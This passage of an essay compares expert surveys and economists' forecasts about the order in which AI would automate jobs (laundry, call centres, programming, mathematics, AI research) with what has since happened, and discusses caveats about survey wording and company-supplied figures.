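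Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Between those two years, the expected date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. All four jobs also moved earlier. Compared with 2016, however, truck driving, retail sales and surgery had moved later, and only AI research had moved earlier. Researchers had therefore started to close the gap between service work and their own work from both ends, although AI research was still the last of the four. (Grace said in July 2025, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon.)

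The dates are unreliable because they depend on how the question was asked. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task in 17 years if they had to name a year for a given probability, and in 34 years if they had to give a probability for a given year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* illustrates the two forms with the retail question. Since each person answered every question in the same form, the form should affect the order of the jobs less than their dates.

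The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every job only by 2116, even though jobs are made up of tasks. They even expected machines to be able to do every task before AI research was automated. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents may have pictured a single result, such as a finished paper, when asked about a task, and a colleague who also decides what is worth studying when asked about a job. If so, the very late date for AI research may partly reflect the wording of the question.

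These surveys also don't reliably show which milestones machines have already reached. Grace and colleagues kept old milestones on the list whether or not they thought machines had reached them, and they asked half the respondents only how likely each one was within ten years or longer periods. A curve fitted to such answers gives a future date even for a task machines can already do. ChatGPT was already writing school essays and simple programs by 2023, but the survey results still put both in the future.

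### Wages, tides and robot bodies

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, compares machines to a rising ocean and tasks to land, whose height is people's advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are high up, and tasks that people and machines do equally well are on the shore. The water rises when machines become cheaper or more intelligent, so the order in which jobs go depends on people's advantage over machines, not on how clever the worker has to be.

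Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, had already turned much the same idea into equations. For each type of job,

output = a × human labour + computer labour,

where *a* is the number of units of computer labour that one unit of human labour is worth at that job. If an hour of human labour costs *w* and an hour of computer labour costs *r*, the same output costs *w*/*a* from a person and *r* from a computer. Employers therefore use computers wherever *a* is less than *w*/*r*.

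Suppose people cost $20 an hour. If computers cost $10 an hour, they take only the jobs in which one person does the work of fewer than two computers. If they cost ten cents an hour, they take every job in which one person does the work of fewer than 200. In this model, computers take more jobs as they get cheaper, beginning with those where they have the greatest advantage over people, so no particular date marks the arrival of machine intelligence.

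The model has a single human wage, but real wages vary widely. A machine that could do an hour of either job for $20 would replace a programmer paid $60 an hour but not a cleaner paid $15. Even if machines were equally good at both jobs, employers would have more reason to automate the better-paid one.

Hall similarly argued in his 2009 post for the Foresight Institute that Moore's law was making robot brains cheaper but had no counterpart for robot bodies. He therefore thought there might be a strange period in which "white-collar workers are replaced by beige boxes" while manual workers still cost less than a capable humanoid robot. He expected this to last only until nanotechnology made bodies cheap, perhaps a decade after AI.

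In the Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* (2009), Hall supposed that a human-level AI might cost $1 million in 2020, $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040. If a robot body always cost $50,000, a figure invented here for illustration, a robot housemaid would cost only 5 per cent more than an AI clerk with no body in 2020, but 51 times as much in 2030.

This fits his forecast about secretaries, who work in offices. It doesn't necessarily rule out truck drivers either, because a truck already has most of the body the job requires. It fits less well with Rosie, because if robot bodies stay expensive, employers might use AI scientists before robot maids.

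The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do any human job within twenty years (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past AI forecasts). He still expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that requires handling rough surroundings flexibly, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He was badly wrong about the date, but his list of the last jobs to go has held up better than the lists in most later surveys.

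### The telephone and the laundry basket

Telephone work is a good test of whether artificial general intelligence would start at a low level of intelligence, because it requires ordinary conversation but not a body. The 2016 respondents expected machines to handle telephone banking as well as human operators by about 2024, without annoying customers more than the operators do.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Only the latest eight of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009 show a fall from a year earlier, and the most recent fall is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries.

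A comparison within middle-income countries makes AI a more plausible cause. Before ChatGPT, call-centre employment there rose in step with other office and administrative work. Afterwards it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This fits Hall's view, since the simplest office work is shrinking first. But the evidence is only a coincidence in timing, and something else may have affected call centres in the same years.

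In the Philippines, by contrast, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7 per cent rise to 1.68 million, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts the industry's growth there with the forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that customer support would be "totally gone". Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion.

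Both sets of figures could be right. American companies may be cutting staff at home and sending some of the remaining work to Manila, which would lower the world total and raise the Philippine one. The Philippine category also includes business services other than answering phones, and its figures stop at the end of 2025.

Neither set shows a job disappearing. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI help let customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A company with a fixed number of problems could then handle them with 13 per cent fewer people. The worldwide fall is less than half that, so either many companies don't yet use such tools fully, or customers are bringing them more problems.

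Progress in automating housework has been slower than experts expected. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected folding laundry to be one of the earliest of the 32 milestones. They thought a robot would do it as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by about 2022, two years before machines could write simple programs and four years before they could write a good school essay. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected laundry to come after both, and also after telephone banking and building a website that takes payments. The AI pioneer John McCarthy may have been wiser in 1978 to estimate that domestic robots were anywhere from five to 500 years away, as Muehlhauser records.

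### Programmers, mathematicians and AI researchers

AI has improved at skilled desk work faster than experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's predictions for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one quarterly set of problems, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The problems change, so later scores could be lower.

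The 2016 survey was less accurate on mathematics. Respondents expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition in about 34 years, around 2050. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of comparable standing for school pupils, and they now also prove new theorems.

The time between the easier and harder tasks matters more for the starting level than the date of either. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take about 24 years to get from writing a good school essay to top-level competition mathematics. It took about three, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to gold-medal results at the Olympiad in 2025. The easier task did come first, as Hall would have expected, but AI went from a clerk's command of language to a gifted mathematician's skill at contest problems in much less than his decade or two.

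AI research is the most important case, because automating it could set off an intelligence explosion. Redwood Research found that models can often complete huge programming jobs when the results can be checked. In a preliminary test, one model matched experts' judgement about which experiments to run. These results don't show that a machine can replace an AI researcher, but they do show that machines can do substantial parts of the job. The 2016 respondents expected AI research to be automated long after surgery, by about 34 years among those who had studied in Europe, 78 among those from Asia and 83 among those from North America.

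The labour market gives little sign that employers replaced clerks first and skilled workers later. Goldman Sachs found that since late 2022 jobs have grown more slowly in the industries most exposed to AI. The Korean news site Newsway, which reported the study in August 2026, lists both call centres and software among those industries. A Stanford study cited by Punongbayan found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in other jobs, mostly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The study presents this as descriptive evidence and does not attribute the gap to AI. If AI is the cause, employers may be cutting entry-level jobs across many occupations instead of eliminating whole occupations in order of difficulty.

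### The expected order and the actual one

The table compares the 2016 survey's dates with what machines can do now.

| Work | Date expected in 2016 | What has happened | Did the forecast hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry at a shop worker's speed | 2022 | Experts still expected it to take years in 2023 | No, too early |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | Call-centre employment has fallen since the end of 2023, but most of the jobs remain | Roughly, as far as anyone can tell |
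| Simple programs | 2024 | Language models write them | Yes, and it came early |
| School history essays | 2026 | Language models write them | Yes, and it came early |
| Truck driving | 2027 | Experts have since moved the date later | Too soon to judge |
| Retail sales | 2031 | Experts have since moved the date later | Too soon to judge |
| Putnam-level mathematics | 2050 | AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | No, decades too late |
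| Surgery | 2053 | Experts have since moved the date later | Too soon to judge |
| Mathematics research | 2059 | AI proves new theorems | No, much too late |
| AI research | 2096 to 2140 | AI does some parts of the job | Too soon for the whole job, but the date looks much too late |

The clearest reversal is between laundry and mathematics. The experts expected a robot to fold clothes nearly thirty years before a machine could match the best young mathematicians, but the mathematics came first, or at best the two came at about the same time. Mathematics also came before truck driving and retail sales, which will be a second reversal unless those jobs are automated soon.

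Hall's remark about office workers and robot bodies has held so far, as has Simon's expectation about rough manual work. Hall's forecast about secretaries and truck drivers is half right. Machines can do much of a secretary's work, but by the time they could, they could also program, and he had said the first human-level AIs would not be programmers.

One objection to such comparisons is that the 2016 survey asked about a truck driver's whole job but only one kind of product from a mathematician. A driver also inspects the load, deals with the customer and copes when a tyre bursts, and a mathematician also teaches. If the survey had asked only about driving a truck along an empty motorway, the forecast might look much better. The objection doesn't apply to the laundry result, because folding clothes is a single task, and a simple one for people.

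### Price, law and trust

Grace and colleagues told respondents in 2022 and 2023 to "think feasibility, not adoption". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not anyone would choose to. Employment figures don't measure feasibility, because a machine might have been able to do a job for ten years without replacing anyone, and a job can shrink for reasons unrelated to machines.

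Price is one reason for the difference, since lower prices can help some workers and hurt others. When machines do part of a job more cheaply, customers may buy so much more of the product that employers need more people for the rest. Hanson gives the example of cars in the 1920s. Machines took over much of their assembly, which raised the wages of car designers, while saddle makers lost income. Philippine call centres may benefit as the designers did, at least for now, if cheaper service brings them new clients.

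Law can also move jobs without any change in what machines can do. Punongbayan points to a Keep Call Centers in America Bill in Congress and to American regulators' proposals to bring call center work back to the United States. Either could make companies postpone expansion in Manila before any rule takes effect. Someone who later looked only at employment figures might blame chatbots for the loss.

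Trust matters most where the customer cares who does the work. The surveys excluded jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. Hanson thinks some rich people will keep paying real people to serve and entertain them, so people may keep a few jobs however intelligent machines become. A waiter in an expensive restaurant could then keep his job longer than a physicist, whether or not his work is harder to imitate.

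The starting level depends on what machines can do, so the fall in call-centre employment and the continued employment of maids are both weaker evidence than they seem. If robots could clean any house but cost $200,000 each, almost every maid would still have a job, even though robot maids like Rosie would already exist.

### Figures from companies

Much of the evidence about work comes from organisations with a stake in what it shows. The Philippine figures come from the industry's association, which wants clients and the government to believe the industry has a future. But its figures are headcounts, which others can compare with payrolls and official statistics. The association has also cut its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million, which suggests it isn't interested only in good news.

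Statements about savings deserve less trust. Revelio Labs reports that TP, a large call-centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme of AI and other cost cuts, but this target doesn't separate the savings from AI from the rest. The head of TaskUs, another operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. He may be right, but he also has a reason to say so, because investors like to hear about savings.

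AI companies have the strongest interest in showing that their models do skilled work, and often only they can observe that work. The share of a company's code that AI writes is a popular measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a programmer spends 40 per cent of the working day writing code, and AI does four-fifths of that writing without creating any extra work. The programmer saves 32 per cent of the day and can do about one and a half times as much work, which is a useful gain but far from replacement. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check the code, or larger, because faster coding makes new projects worthwhile.

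The share of AI research that a model leads is even harder to measure, since somebody has to decide what counts as leading and how much each piece of work is worth. Such figures can show a trend within one company if it keeps the same method. They can't show whether AI has gone further in replacing researchers than telephone operators, because nobody has measured both jobs the same way.
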